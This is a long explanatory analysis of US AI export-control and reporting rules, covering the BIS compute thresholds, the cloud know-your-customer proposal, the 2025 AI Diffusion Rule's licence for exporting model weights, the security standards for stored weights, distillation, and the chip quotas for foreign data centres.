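The warning would be imperfect, because a company may use a large cluster to serve existing models to customers rather than to train new ones. Smaller clusters can also reach 10^26 operations, in 58 days with 50,000 of the same chips or 289 days with 10,000. The owner would have to report such a run, but BIS would have had no report of the cluster beforehand. For biological models, the cluster threshold gives no useful warning, because a thousand chips, a hundredth of the reportable number, can reach 10^23 operations in less than three days.

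Unlike total processing performance (TPP), both thresholds also count operations without regard to the length of the numbers. An owner would need about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but only about 50,500 on 8-bit numbers. The proposal referred to the cluster's theoretical maximum for AI training, which presumably meant the fastest format in which developers train, but it did not name one. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, objected to the use of computing thresholds. Their basic weakness is that they measure the effort that goes into a model and only indirectly what the model can do.

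### Foreign customers of American clouds

Under the quarterly reporting rule, if a company in Shanghai rented an American cluster over the internet, the owner would have had to report the cluster, but the tenant would not have had to report what it trained. BIS had already proposed a separate rule for such tenants in January 2024.

That proposal combined two presidential orders. Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, told Commerce to propose know-your-customer rules for American cloud providers, because hackers were renting American servers for attacks and moving to other servers before investigators could trace them. Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreigners who trained large models, and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers, which rent computing power from an American provider and sell it on. The legal basis for these duties was the International Emergency Economic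 Powers Act, the main statute behind American sanctions, and not the Defense Production Act.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, contains the text of the proposed rule. Under the proposed rule, a cloud provider had to find out whether a customer and its beneficial owners were American before opening an account. A beneficial owner was a person who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25 percent of it. The provider therefore had to identify a Chinese investor with a 30 percent stake in a Delaware company, but not necessarily five investors with 20 percent each. For foreigners, it had to collect and verify names, addresses, means of payment and other details, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed.

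A provider had 15 days to report a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large model that might be used in cyberattacks. The report had to include:

- the customer's identity and means of payment
- the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates
- the kind of chip
- the customer's arrangements for protecting the weights, and any thefts or similar incidents in the past four years

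The duty also covered less direct arrangements. An American company that invested in a foreign AI developer and paid partly in cloud credits had to report the deal if it had reason to believe the developer would use the credits to train such a model.

A provider might be able to notice a large run without looking at the customer's data. It knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long, so it can work out the maximum number of operations with the formula above. The order's provisional definition of a reportable model required both a run of more than 10^26 operations and a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. A foreign customer who spent 58 days training on 50,000 chips would have met only the condition on total operations. BIS planned to publish its own technical conditions separately.

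Resellers were harder to supervise. The American provider had to ensure that each foreign reseller ran its own identity checks, certify this to Commerce every year, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed its failings. A reseller's report on a training run went to the provider first and could reach Commerce as late as 30 days after the transaction, by which time a run started immediately on the cluster in the example would have finished.

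Unlike the quarterly reporting rules, the cloud proposal would have let Commerce forbid providers to open or keep accounts for certain foreign customers. These were people with a pattern of using American clouds for cyberattacks, and people in a country where many others did so. Training a large model would not in itself have been grounds for a ban. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, and a ban would have lapsed after a year unless Commerce extended it.

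### Objections and replies

The Defense Production Act was a surprising basis for AI safety reports. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, noted that the order relied on this "Cold War–era law". Arguably, Congress meant the Act to secure supplies for defence, and a permanent duty to report safety tests is closer to ordinary regulation. BIS answered in its proposal that the Act expressly covers studies of industry's ability to support the national defence, that "national defense" includes homeland security, and that the armed forces could not rely on models whose flaws the government did not know. This is a reasonable reading of a broad statute, though it justifies a survey of suppliers more easily than questions about self-replication. The quarterly rule never got far enough for a company to challenge this reading in court.

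BIS itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Act forbids the government to publish what companies submit unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. That protects a company's secrets from its competitors but does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. Such a service would find the collection valuable because it would describe, in one place, the location of every large American cluster and how each developer guards its weights.

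The burden of the quarterly reports seems minor. BIS expected them to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies that can afford very large clusters. The cloud proposal would have affected far more firms, because it applied to every American company that rented out basic computing resources, even as a free trial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It asked the government to revise or rescind Executive Order 13984 and encourage good security practices instead.

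Commerce had heard similar complaints in 2021, when 21 commenters responded to an early notice about the identity rules. It replied in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) that the new text took account of each provider's size and risks. Providers with an approved programme against abuse could also be exempted from the identity checks, but not from reporting training runs. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that this flexibility came with too little guidance on what a "risk-based" programme had to contain, and that the proposal's definition of the services covered was incoherent. Many of these difficulties arose because one rule dealt with both hackers, who may need a single cheap server, and AI developers, who need thousands of expensive chips. A rule for AI training alone could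 have left out most small providers.

Some 2021 commenters warned that the threat of bans would drive foreign customers to cloud providers based in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied only that it had tried to minimise the cost to American business, though the proposed text required Commerce to consider competitive disadvantage before imposing a ban. The warning is convincing for customers who need little computing power and can easily switch. A developer seeking 100,000 advanced chips on one network would have had far fewer alternatives. Other commenters worried about European and Californian privacy law. Commerce answered that those laws either did not protect the information or contained exemptions allowing providers to collect it.

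### The revocation and what remained

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. This ended the order's provisional thresholds and its instruction to collect reports from developers and cluster owners. It also removed the presidential instructions behind two parts of the cloud proposal, the identity checks by resellers and the reports on foreign training runs. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could probably send AI companies another survey without new legislation. An order of June 2026 took up some of the same tasks, but it made government review of advanced models voluntary and did not require licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

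The rest of the cloud proposal still has a legal basis in Executive Order 13984, so Commerce could still require American providers to identify their foreign customers. A March 2026 presidential notice on the national emergency over cyberattacks records the revocation of Executive Order 14110 but still lists Executive Order 13984 among the measures taken (Federal Register, 2026).

By late 2026 it had apparently not done so, and both proposals seem to be dormant. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an undated tracker entry, lists no action on the cloud proposal after comments closed in April 2024. In July 2026 the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* summarised Commerce's agenda of pending, completed and withdrawn rules and mentioned neither proposal. The summary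 covers only rules that affect international trade, so Commerce may have formally withdrawn one or both proposals without the summary listing it.

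## The 2025 licence for exporting model weights

The reporting rules would have required companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when they were training a very large model, but would not have stopped them from sending the finished model abroad. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which required permission to export such models. Most of the rule dealt with chips for foreign data centres, but it also added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to the Commerce Control List.

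BIS never enforced 4E091 and removed it in November 2026, so there is no record of how officials would have handled an application. The text is still worth studying because anyone drafting a licence for weights must also decide which models to cover, how to treat a model that someone has trained further, and what to do about models that anyone can download.

### Why license a file

Since 2022 BIS had restricted chip exports to China, partly to keep Chinese developers from training the most advanced models. But someone who copies a trained model gets the result of the training without needing the chips. Training a model with 400 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, might occupy 100,000 advanced chips for about a month. At two bytes per parameter, the resulting file is 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk drive and takes about 11 minutes to send over a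 ten-gigabit connection.

BIS considered even one diversion an extreme risk. A terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's full capabilities permanently, and nobody could stop it from making more copies. Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that developers train into their models, such as refusing to help with a chemical weapon.

Anyone who obtains the file also needs chips to run the model. Ten H100s have just enough memory to hold 800 gigabytes, and a service for millions of people needs far more chips. Chip controls would still limit how widely a foreign army could use a stolen model, but they would do much less to hinder a small group that wanted help with a single weapon.

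BIS deliberately did not require a licence for hosted access. A company in Brazil could still query a model hosted in Virginia, but exporting the model's weights to that company required a licence. This was a sensible distinction in early 2025, because a provider that keeps the weights can monitor how customers use the model, end their access, and fix safeguards that prove weak. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's server.

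### Who needed permission

The new entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The licence requirement applied to every country, including Canada and the United Kingdom, but a licence exception removed it for most transfers to companies based in the United States or 18 allies:

- Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan
- Canada
- Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom

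These companies could receive weights anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), provided that they stored them in a facility that met BIS's security standards. The location of the company's headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, therefore mattered more than the location of the server:

| Where the weights go | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|
| An American company's data centre in Ireland or India | No licence, if the site is secure enough |
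| A French company's data centre in Brazil | No licence, if the site is secure enough |
| An Indian company's data centre in India | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| An Indian company's subsidiary in London | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| An American company's data centre in Shanghai | A licence, probably with a presumption of denial |

The last row includes "probably" because BIS described its review policy inconsistently. In one passage of its explanation, BIS said it would presume denial for every application. In another, it said it would presume approval for applications to send weights to the 18 allies, and denial for all other destinations. In the regulation, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, the presumption of denial applied only to end users headquartered outside the listed countries, so it did not cover the American company in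 Shanghai. The most natural reading is that BIS meant to favour allied companies that could not use the exception, for example because a data centre did not meet the security standards, and to refuse nearly everyone else.

The rule also applied to models trained abroad. A Paris developer that had trained a model in France on Nvidia chips needed the exception or a licence to send the weights to Brazil, because the foreign direct product rule for weights made them subject to US law. The developer could not avoid this requirement by training the model a little more on uncontrolled chips, or by quantisation, which shrinks the file by storing each number less precisely. On paper, even a Chinese company needed an American licence to send such weights from Shanghai to its own office in Singapore, though BIS had no obvious way to detect the transfer.

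Letting a foreign engineer in California see controlled weights would normally be a deemed export, but BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the listed allies. Without the exemption, an American laboratory would have needed licences for many of its own researchers. If officials had followed the harsher passage in BIS's explanation, they would also have presumed denial for some allied companies' staff.

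Cloud providers had to watch for customers who might export a model. Suppose an American provider rents chips in Texas to the American subsidiary of an Indian company, and the subsidiary trains a model above the threshold. The weights are still in the United States, but the subsidiary may well send them to its parent. BIS told providers to treat this as a red flag and ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation.

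BIS would probably not have received many licence applications at first. It assessed that developers in practice kept tight control of their most advanced closed models, and a developer that does not sell its weights has no foreign buyers to seek licences for. A developer may still want copies on servers abroad to give nearby customers faster service, but it could usually have done that under the exception. The rule's main practical effect might therefore have been on how companies guarded those servers.

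### Guarding stored weights

The exception required a storage site to meet three groups of standards, one on the security of the building and its networks, one specific to AI systems, and one on staff. Companies would have had until January 15, 2026 to comply, eight months longer than they had for the licence requirement.

BIS based the general security requirements on FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a response time of 15 minutes.

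The AI standards were more original. Companies had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data. They also had to work out how fast information needed to flow through each interface to the weights, and cap it at that speed. The cap is meant to slow down an intruder copying the weights off the server, so that the company has time to notice.

Stricter rules applied to any interface through which someone could extract the weights in six months or less. For the 800-gigabyte model, the corresponding speed is:

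800,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds = about 51,000 bytes a second

This is roughly 8,000 words of plain text a second, which a popular chatbot could easily exceed. The company could run an interface that fast only if it offered just narrow, well-defined functions, such as answering questions or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), and was secured against attempts to extract the model. An ordinary file-transfer connection would not have qualified. The limit gets looser as models grow, because a file ten times the size takes ten times as long to copy at the same speed, and tighter if someone can compress the weights first.

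Companies also had to screen staff who could enter the data centre unescorted and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of China or another country in Group D:5. People who had worked for private companies based in those countries could be hired with additional vetting.

These standards are demanding, and a government could adopt them without any export licence. That might have been better, because BIS applied them to exports and to validated end users, the data-centre operators it approved in advance. The rule did not require an American developer to meet them if it kept its weights at home and did not seek approval. Yet most of the weights worth stealing were in the United States, where they could be copied as easily as abroad.

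### Just over and just under 10^26

BIS based the threshold on training operations because it regarded them as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It set the threshold at 10^26 because weaker models were already on servers around the world, some of them foreign, so requiring a licence to export them would have been ineffective. BIS also expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

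A developer can estimate its position with a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only these active parameters count.

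Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

The result is 4 percent below the threshold, so the developer may send the weights to a customer in India without a licence under 4E091. But BIS counted later training too. Each further trillion tokens adds 2.4 × 10^24 operations:

| Training so far | Total operations | Covered by 4E091? |
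|---|---|---|
| 40 trillion tokens | 9.60 × 10^25 | No |
| 41 trillion tokens | 9.84 × 10^25 | No |
| 42 trillion tokens | 1.008 × 10^26 | Yes |

The developer could therefore export the model in March and need a licence for a slightly improved version in April. The March version would have most of the same capabilities, and its buyer could keep training it. Any numerical threshold has this problem, but it is worse for models than for chips, because an exporter cannot improve an H100's performance by 5 percent after selling it.

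It was also unclear which operations counted. BIS excluded the collection and curation of training data, which made sense when developers mostly gathered text from the internet, but developers now also have models write much of the material. If the developer has its finished model write five trillion tokens of worked solutions and then trains it on the best trillion, the writing takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, at two per parameter per token, and the training takes 2.4 × 10^24. The model needs a licence if both count, because the total is then 1.024 × 10^26, but not if the writing is treated as data collection, which leaves the total at 9.84 × 10^25. BIS did not address this in its explanation.

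### Open models and the moving threshold

BIS did not require a licence for published weights. When it issued the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Small companies had built translation software on them, for example, and independent researchers used them to study safety. An article in Just Security also gave a political reason, the intense backlash against California's Senate Bill 1047. The article argued that controls on open models would be porous, and that developers should instead choose how to release each model according to its risks.

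The exclusion extended to private versions of published models, within limits. A company could train an open model further and keep the result closed, as long as the added operations did not exceed the higher of two figures:

- 2 × 10^25 operations
- 25 percent of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one

If the second of these training runs took 9.6 × 10^25 operations, the company could add 2.4 × 10^25, or another ten trillion tokens for a model of the size above, and export the weights without a licence, even though the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. A developer that started with its own closed model of the same size would need a licence after adding 4 × 10^24 operations, a sixth as much. The difference is defensible, because adversaries who had the chips could download the open model and do the extra training themselves.

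A second provision raised the threshold as better models were published. A closed model was exempt if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. For example, if someone published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would no longer need a licence. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model when a better one was free. This improved on the supercomputer controls of the 1990s, which required officials to keep announcing new limits as computers got faster.

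But it would have been awkward to apply. Exporters would have had to compare models using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", or ask officials for an opinion. The release of a model that did very well on tests of mathematics and programming would free a closed model from control even if the closed model was better at designing pathogens. The number of operations is also a poor measure of capability. Suppose one developer publishes an excellent model that takes only 5 × 10^25 operations to match, and a competitor has a worse closed model trained on 2 × 10^26. The closed model would apparently still need a licence, although BIS's explanation said that such models were exempt.

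By 2026 the threshold would also have depended largely on Chinese companies. Hedlin (2026) reported in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, and cited an estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the cyber capabilities of leading open models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones. If the gap on general benchmarks was similar, each closed model would have stayed under the control for perhaps half a year after its release. The control would only have delayed access, but a delay of that length has some value because it gives software companies time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools.

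### Publication, theft and distillation

Because the rule excluded open weights, a developer that BIS barred from sending its weights to one customer in India could publish them for the whole world without asking. The standards for approved data centres stated that nothing in them prevented intentional publication. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post, criticised the exclusion for leaving most open-source AI development outside the export rules. BIS was presumably relying on commercial self-interest, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model usually wants to charge for it. This incentive restrains companies that sell access to models, but not a state-backed developer or a company that makes its money from something else.

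Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate because large open models need specialised hardware, but some open models run on a personal device, which may leave no chokepoint. Washington also cannot control whether foreign companies keep publishing their best models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for both openness and "security and controllability", and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

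Thieves would ignore a licence requirement, so the rule could help prevent theft only through its security standards and by limiting the number of places that held a copy. A company that has to justify each foreign copy will probably make fewer of them, which reduces the risk because every additional data centre has its own staff and weaknesses.

Distillation gets around the control without anyone copying the weights. A company sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It might gather ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or ten billion tokens. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on them takes:

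6 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 operations

This is 0.006 percent of the threshold, and a hundred H100s could do it in less than two days. The company needs a reasonably good starting model, so distillation does not replace the whole original training run. But distillation can still pass on skills that the first developer spent a lot of money developing, such as how to work through a long programming task.

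Anthropic has frequently warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities from its models by querying them systematically, according to Harvard Law Review. This technique, called distillation, is not in itself illegal, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

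A licence for exporting weights was the wrong tool against distillation, because the distiller never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review compares a model's answers to object code, which is exempt from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By analogy, an answer would not count as an export of the model's weights just because answers can be used to distil the model. To prevent distillation, a government has to regulate accounts and queries instead, for example by requiring providers to identify large customers and look for suspicious patterns of use. Distillers can respond by spreading their queries over many accounts or buying access through resellers.

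Another article in Just Security argues that frontier models can probably generate technical information that the export rules already control, and that this problem remains however a government regulates weights.

This fits a broader pattern. As Sherman (2026) describes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. A licence for weights can still be useful, because a foreign laboratory that receives the file gets the original model at once, while one that has to distil it gets an imperfect imitation some months later. The licence would have closed the easiest route, which is worth doing if the burden is small.

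### Licensing training methods

A rival laboratory can also hire people who know how a model was made. BIS did not require a licence for sharing this knowledge. It reasoned that model architectures and supporting code were often public, or easier to reverse engineer than new weights were to train. Anyone with the architecture and code would still need either the finished weights or thousands of advanced chips.

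BIS still treated methods as important. It attributed closed models' lead partly to "proprietary algorithmic advances", which let their developers get more capability from the same number of operations. Its security standards put secret training techniques in the highest class, along with the weights.

A good method may be worth more than a single set of model weights. If a new technique halves the operations needed to reach a given level of capability, a laboratory with 50,000 chips can do what used to take 100,000, and it can do so again with its next model. The technique also weakens the control on weights, because an equally capable model that once took 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train now takes 9 × 10^25 and falls below the threshold.

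BIS could have written an entry for technology required to train models with more than 10^26 operations. This would have suited the EAR better than controlling weights did, because the EAR's technology rules were designed for know-how. It might have worked for formal transfers, such as an American developer agreeing to give a foreign partner its training code and teach the partner's engineers to use it. Such a deal has identifiable parties, written contracts and time to apply for a licence beforehand.

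The boundary would have been difficult to draw. The EAR generally require controlled techniques to be peculiar to the listed item, but many techniques that improve a very large model also improve a small one. A narrow definition would have missed most useful techniques, while a broad one would have covered much of ordinary machine learning. Researchers could also have freed a technique from the rules by publishing it. If BIS had tried to stop them, it would have restricted scientific papers, which have a much clearer claim to be speech than weights do.

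Applying the licence to staff would have been the hardest part. An American laboratory would have needed deemed-export licences for foreign researchers who took part in ordinary meetings, unless BIS repeated the exemption it gave for weights. With the exemption, the licence would not have affected these researchers until they left. An engineer who then moved to Beijing and explained a controlled technique to a new employer would have broken the law, but prosecutors would have had to prove what the engineer said and separate it from general skill. The threat of prosecution might have deterred some people from sharing techniques, but it might also have led others to avoid American laboratories. A country that relies on foreign researchers to stay ahead could lose more from their absence than it gained from the deterrence.

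A licence for methods therefore looks workable for contracts and code but mostly unworkable for people. For people, secrecy inside the laboratory is probably more useful, because an engineer who has seen only one part of the training process can reveal only that part.

### Withdrawal before enforcement

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the licence requirement, but before that date the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The public docket had received 67 comments by then (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

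The new administration was also more enthusiastic about open models. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the United States opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). The Biden rule had also exempted open models, so this was less of a change than it may seem.

The formal repeal took much longer. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* noted in 2026 that 4E091 was still in the regulations and BIS was still not enforcing it. For the eighteen months between the compliance date and the repeal, an American developer sending closed weights abroad could in practice ignore 4E091, although the regulations still required a licence.

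## The 2025 limits on data centres abroad and the allies' objections

The AI Diffusion Rule's controls on chips would have affected many more companies than its licence requirement for model weights, because far more companies buy AI chips than train models with 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to send the most advanced chips (class 3A090.a) to any country. Exporters had previously needed one mainly for China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo and, since October 2023, for parts of the Middle East and Central Asia.

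BIS expected to allow most of these sales. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, explained in the Lawfare podcast *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025) that export rules generally start with a worldwide licence requirement and then list the exceptions. This rule's exceptions depended mainly on where the buyer was headquartered and how much computing power it wanted.

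### Three groups of countries

BIS sorted countries into three groups, much as the Clinton administration had used four for supercomputers. The first group was the United States and the same 18 allies whose companies could receive model weights. A company based and located in one of these countries could buy any number of chips without a licence. It had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies based or located outside the group, and not to rent such companies the computing power to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Once the company's purchases reached a total processing performance (TPP) of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s, the exporter had to send BIS the certificate.

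BIS said it had chosen countries whose governments had taken measures against diversion, and whose "ecosystem" would encourage firms to use AI in ways that served the countries' shared interests with the United States. It did not explain how it had measured either quality, or why Norway qualified and Portugal did not. Heim noted that the first group included every ally with an important role in making semiconductors. The United States needs those countries' cooperation to keep chipmaking equipment out of China, so it had a practical reason not to offend them.

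BIS continued to presume denial of licences for exports to the embargoed countries and Macau. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, lists China, Russia, Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua in this group.

Every other country fell into the middle group, which had more than 120 members according to PYMNTS's *Data Centers, AI Rules, Chip Limits and OpenAI Talks Policy*. The research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) that the group included both Singapore, which the United States allows to buy F-35 fighters, and Yemen, from which attackers were bombing tankers.

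### Quotas for the middle group

A buyer in a middle-group country could get chips in three ways: under an exception for small orders, with an ordinary licence, or by getting BIS to approve it in advance as a validated end user. Each had its own limit, which BIS set in TPP:

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
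| Ordinary licences, if the country's government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, late 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, late 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 269,900 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

The last column shows each figure divided by the H100's TPP of 15,832, rounded to the nearest hundred. BIS apparently calculated the figures by multiplying round numbers of chips by a slightly lower rating, since 633 million is exactly 40,000 times 15,825.

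The small-order exception was generous for a university or an ordinary business. Heim put the price of a leading chip at more than $20,000, so a buyer could spend at least $34 million a year without a licence. But those chips would not be enough to train a frontier model. At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, a year's allowance of 1,700 H100s would take about 4.7 years to perform 10^26 operations.

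BIS tried to stop larger buyers from splitting their orders. Subsidiaries of the same parent shared one limit, and the exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that it was still under its limit, and the exporter had to send BIS this certificate within 30 days of shipping. Someone could still have set up ten companies with no visible connection and bought 17,000 chips through them, unless BIS noticed a pattern in the certificates.

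For larger orders, BIS would presume approval until it had licensed a country's full allocation of chips, and would then refuse further applications. It planned to publish running totals on its website. Each application had to include a purchase order, which could be conditional on the licence, and licences normally lasted a year. These conditions made it harder for a company to use up a country's allocation with orders it did not intend to complete.

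Each newer chip would have used more of the allocation. Nvidia's B200, which was replacing the H100 in 2025, has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country could have licensed only about 22,000 of them, with the same combined peak performance as the larger number of H100s.

A country could have acquired far more than the 50,000 chips that many reports described as its cap. Small orders did not count towards the allocation, as Tom's Hardware noted, and neither did the chips that validated end users bought.

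### Universal and national validated end users

BIS had opened its validated end user scheme to data centres in October 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule split the scheme in two. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could become a universal validated end user, which gave it a single approval for data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group. A company based in a middle-group country could become a national validated end user, but needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to operate.

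The limits on universal validated end users were shares of all the advanced AI chips that the company and its affiliates owned. The Bureau of Industry and Security set them in its guidelines for the scheme:

- An American company could place no more than 50 percent outside the United States.
- Any universal validated end user could place no more than 25 percent in the middle-group countries together.
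- It could place no more than 7 percent in any one of those countries.

An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s therefore had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and at least 750,000 in the United States and the 18 allies combined. It could put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them. A French company did not have to keep any chips in France and could have put them all in Germany.

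National validated end users had fixed limits that rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. BIS estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, and set each limit about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind that estimate.

Both kinds of operator needed permission to train a model with more than 10^26 operations in a middle-group country. Without it, they could still use their chips there to run finished models for customers, and to fine-tune an advanced model if this took no more than a quarter of the operations used in its original training.

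### Sixty thousand chips in Warsaw

Suppose that in early 2026, with the rule in force, an American cloud company and a Polish one each want to install 60,000 H100s in Warsaw. Each order costs at least $1.2 billion, and its TPP is:

60,000 × 15,832 = 949,920,000

This exceeds Poland's entire allocation of 790 million, so the Polish company cannot use an ordinary licence unless its government has given the assurances that raise the allocation. Both companies apply to become validated end users:

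| | American company | Polish company |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Universal | National, for Poland only |
| Time for a decision | 30 days from a complete application | No deadline |
| Limit on chips in Poland | 7 percent of all its advanced AI chips | 1.899 billion TPP, or about 120,000 H100s |
| Role of the Polish government | None for the application | An arrangement with the United States |
| Customers | No list required | List of current and potential customers |

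The American company passes the 7 percent test only if it owns the equivalent of at least 857,000 H100s, including those for Warsaw. If it is already approved but did not name the Warsaw site in its application, it must notify BIS 180 days before the first chips arrive.

Both companies must show that they can meet the security standards that applied to stored model weights. They must have no ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of embargoed countries, and must no longer depend on AI chips or advanced networking equipment from Chinese companies. They must also disclose Chinese shareholders and lenders, though a company listed on an allied stock exchange can leave out very small stakes. The chips need a secure route to the data centre and a verifiable method of disposal.

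The Polish company must also show that it can tell whether its chips have left Poland. BIS suggested measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a nearby secure server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server in Warsaw within two milliseconds, enough time for a 400-kilometre round trip, can be at most about 200 kilometres away.

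After approval, both companies report their chip inventory every January and July, and give a full count for each data centre every February and August. The Polish company's January and July reports must also list its current customers. Both companies must keep records for five years and let BIS audit them.

An American company with fewer chips, such as 200,000 H100s, would have had difficulty with the same order, because it could have placed only 14,000 of them in Poland as a universal validated end user. It could have applied for an ordinary licence instead, but the regulation could be read in two ways on how BIS would review the application. The company had a presumption of approval either because it was based in the United States, or only up to Poland's allocation because it was shipping to a middle-group country. BIS's explanation of the rule supported the first reading.

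### Why BIS wanted the largest clusters nearby

BIS argued that the risk of diversion existed everywhere, and cited reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls didn't cover. It also acknowledged that American developers might have to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead, and that the world could not get the full benefit of AI without large numbers of chips. It therefore tried to keep the clusters that could train the most advanced models in countries it trusted, while letting other countries run models and train less advanced ones.

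The location of a cluster matters because the host government could seize the chips, or pressure the operator into renting them to someone the US government wanted to exclude. BIS evidently considered the risk of seizure, since it required validated end users to have procedures to prevent it.

The rule also gave the United States something to bargain with. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms of the market for the most powerful AI. A middle-group government could double its country's allocation by promising to protect the chips, and a local operator could get several times as many by meeting American security standards. Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (RAND, 2025) similarly called computing power a strategic leverage point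 for shaping how AI spreads.

BIS gave no separate reason for making American companies keep half their computing power at home, but cheap electricity abroad is a likely one. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 150 megawatts, and a company facing a wait of years for a grid connection in Virginia may prefer a country that offers cheap power immediately. If several companies made that choice, the United States could lose much of its computing power even if no chips were diverted. But limiting foreign data centres does not speed up grid connections at home, so the rule could have left companies with less computing power overall. On January 14, 2025, the day after BIS released the rule, President Biden ordered federal agencies to make sites available for AI data centres, which addressed the power shortage more directly.

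### The case from RAND and CNAS

Heim and Janet Egan, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defended much of the rule in their discussion with Frazier. Heim identified two gaps in the earlier controls. Smugglers could send chips to a country next to China and then move them across the border, and a Chinese company could use chips in the neighbouring country over the internet. Under a worldwide licence requirement, the US government would know where the chips were, and the conditions on approved data centres would restrict who used them.

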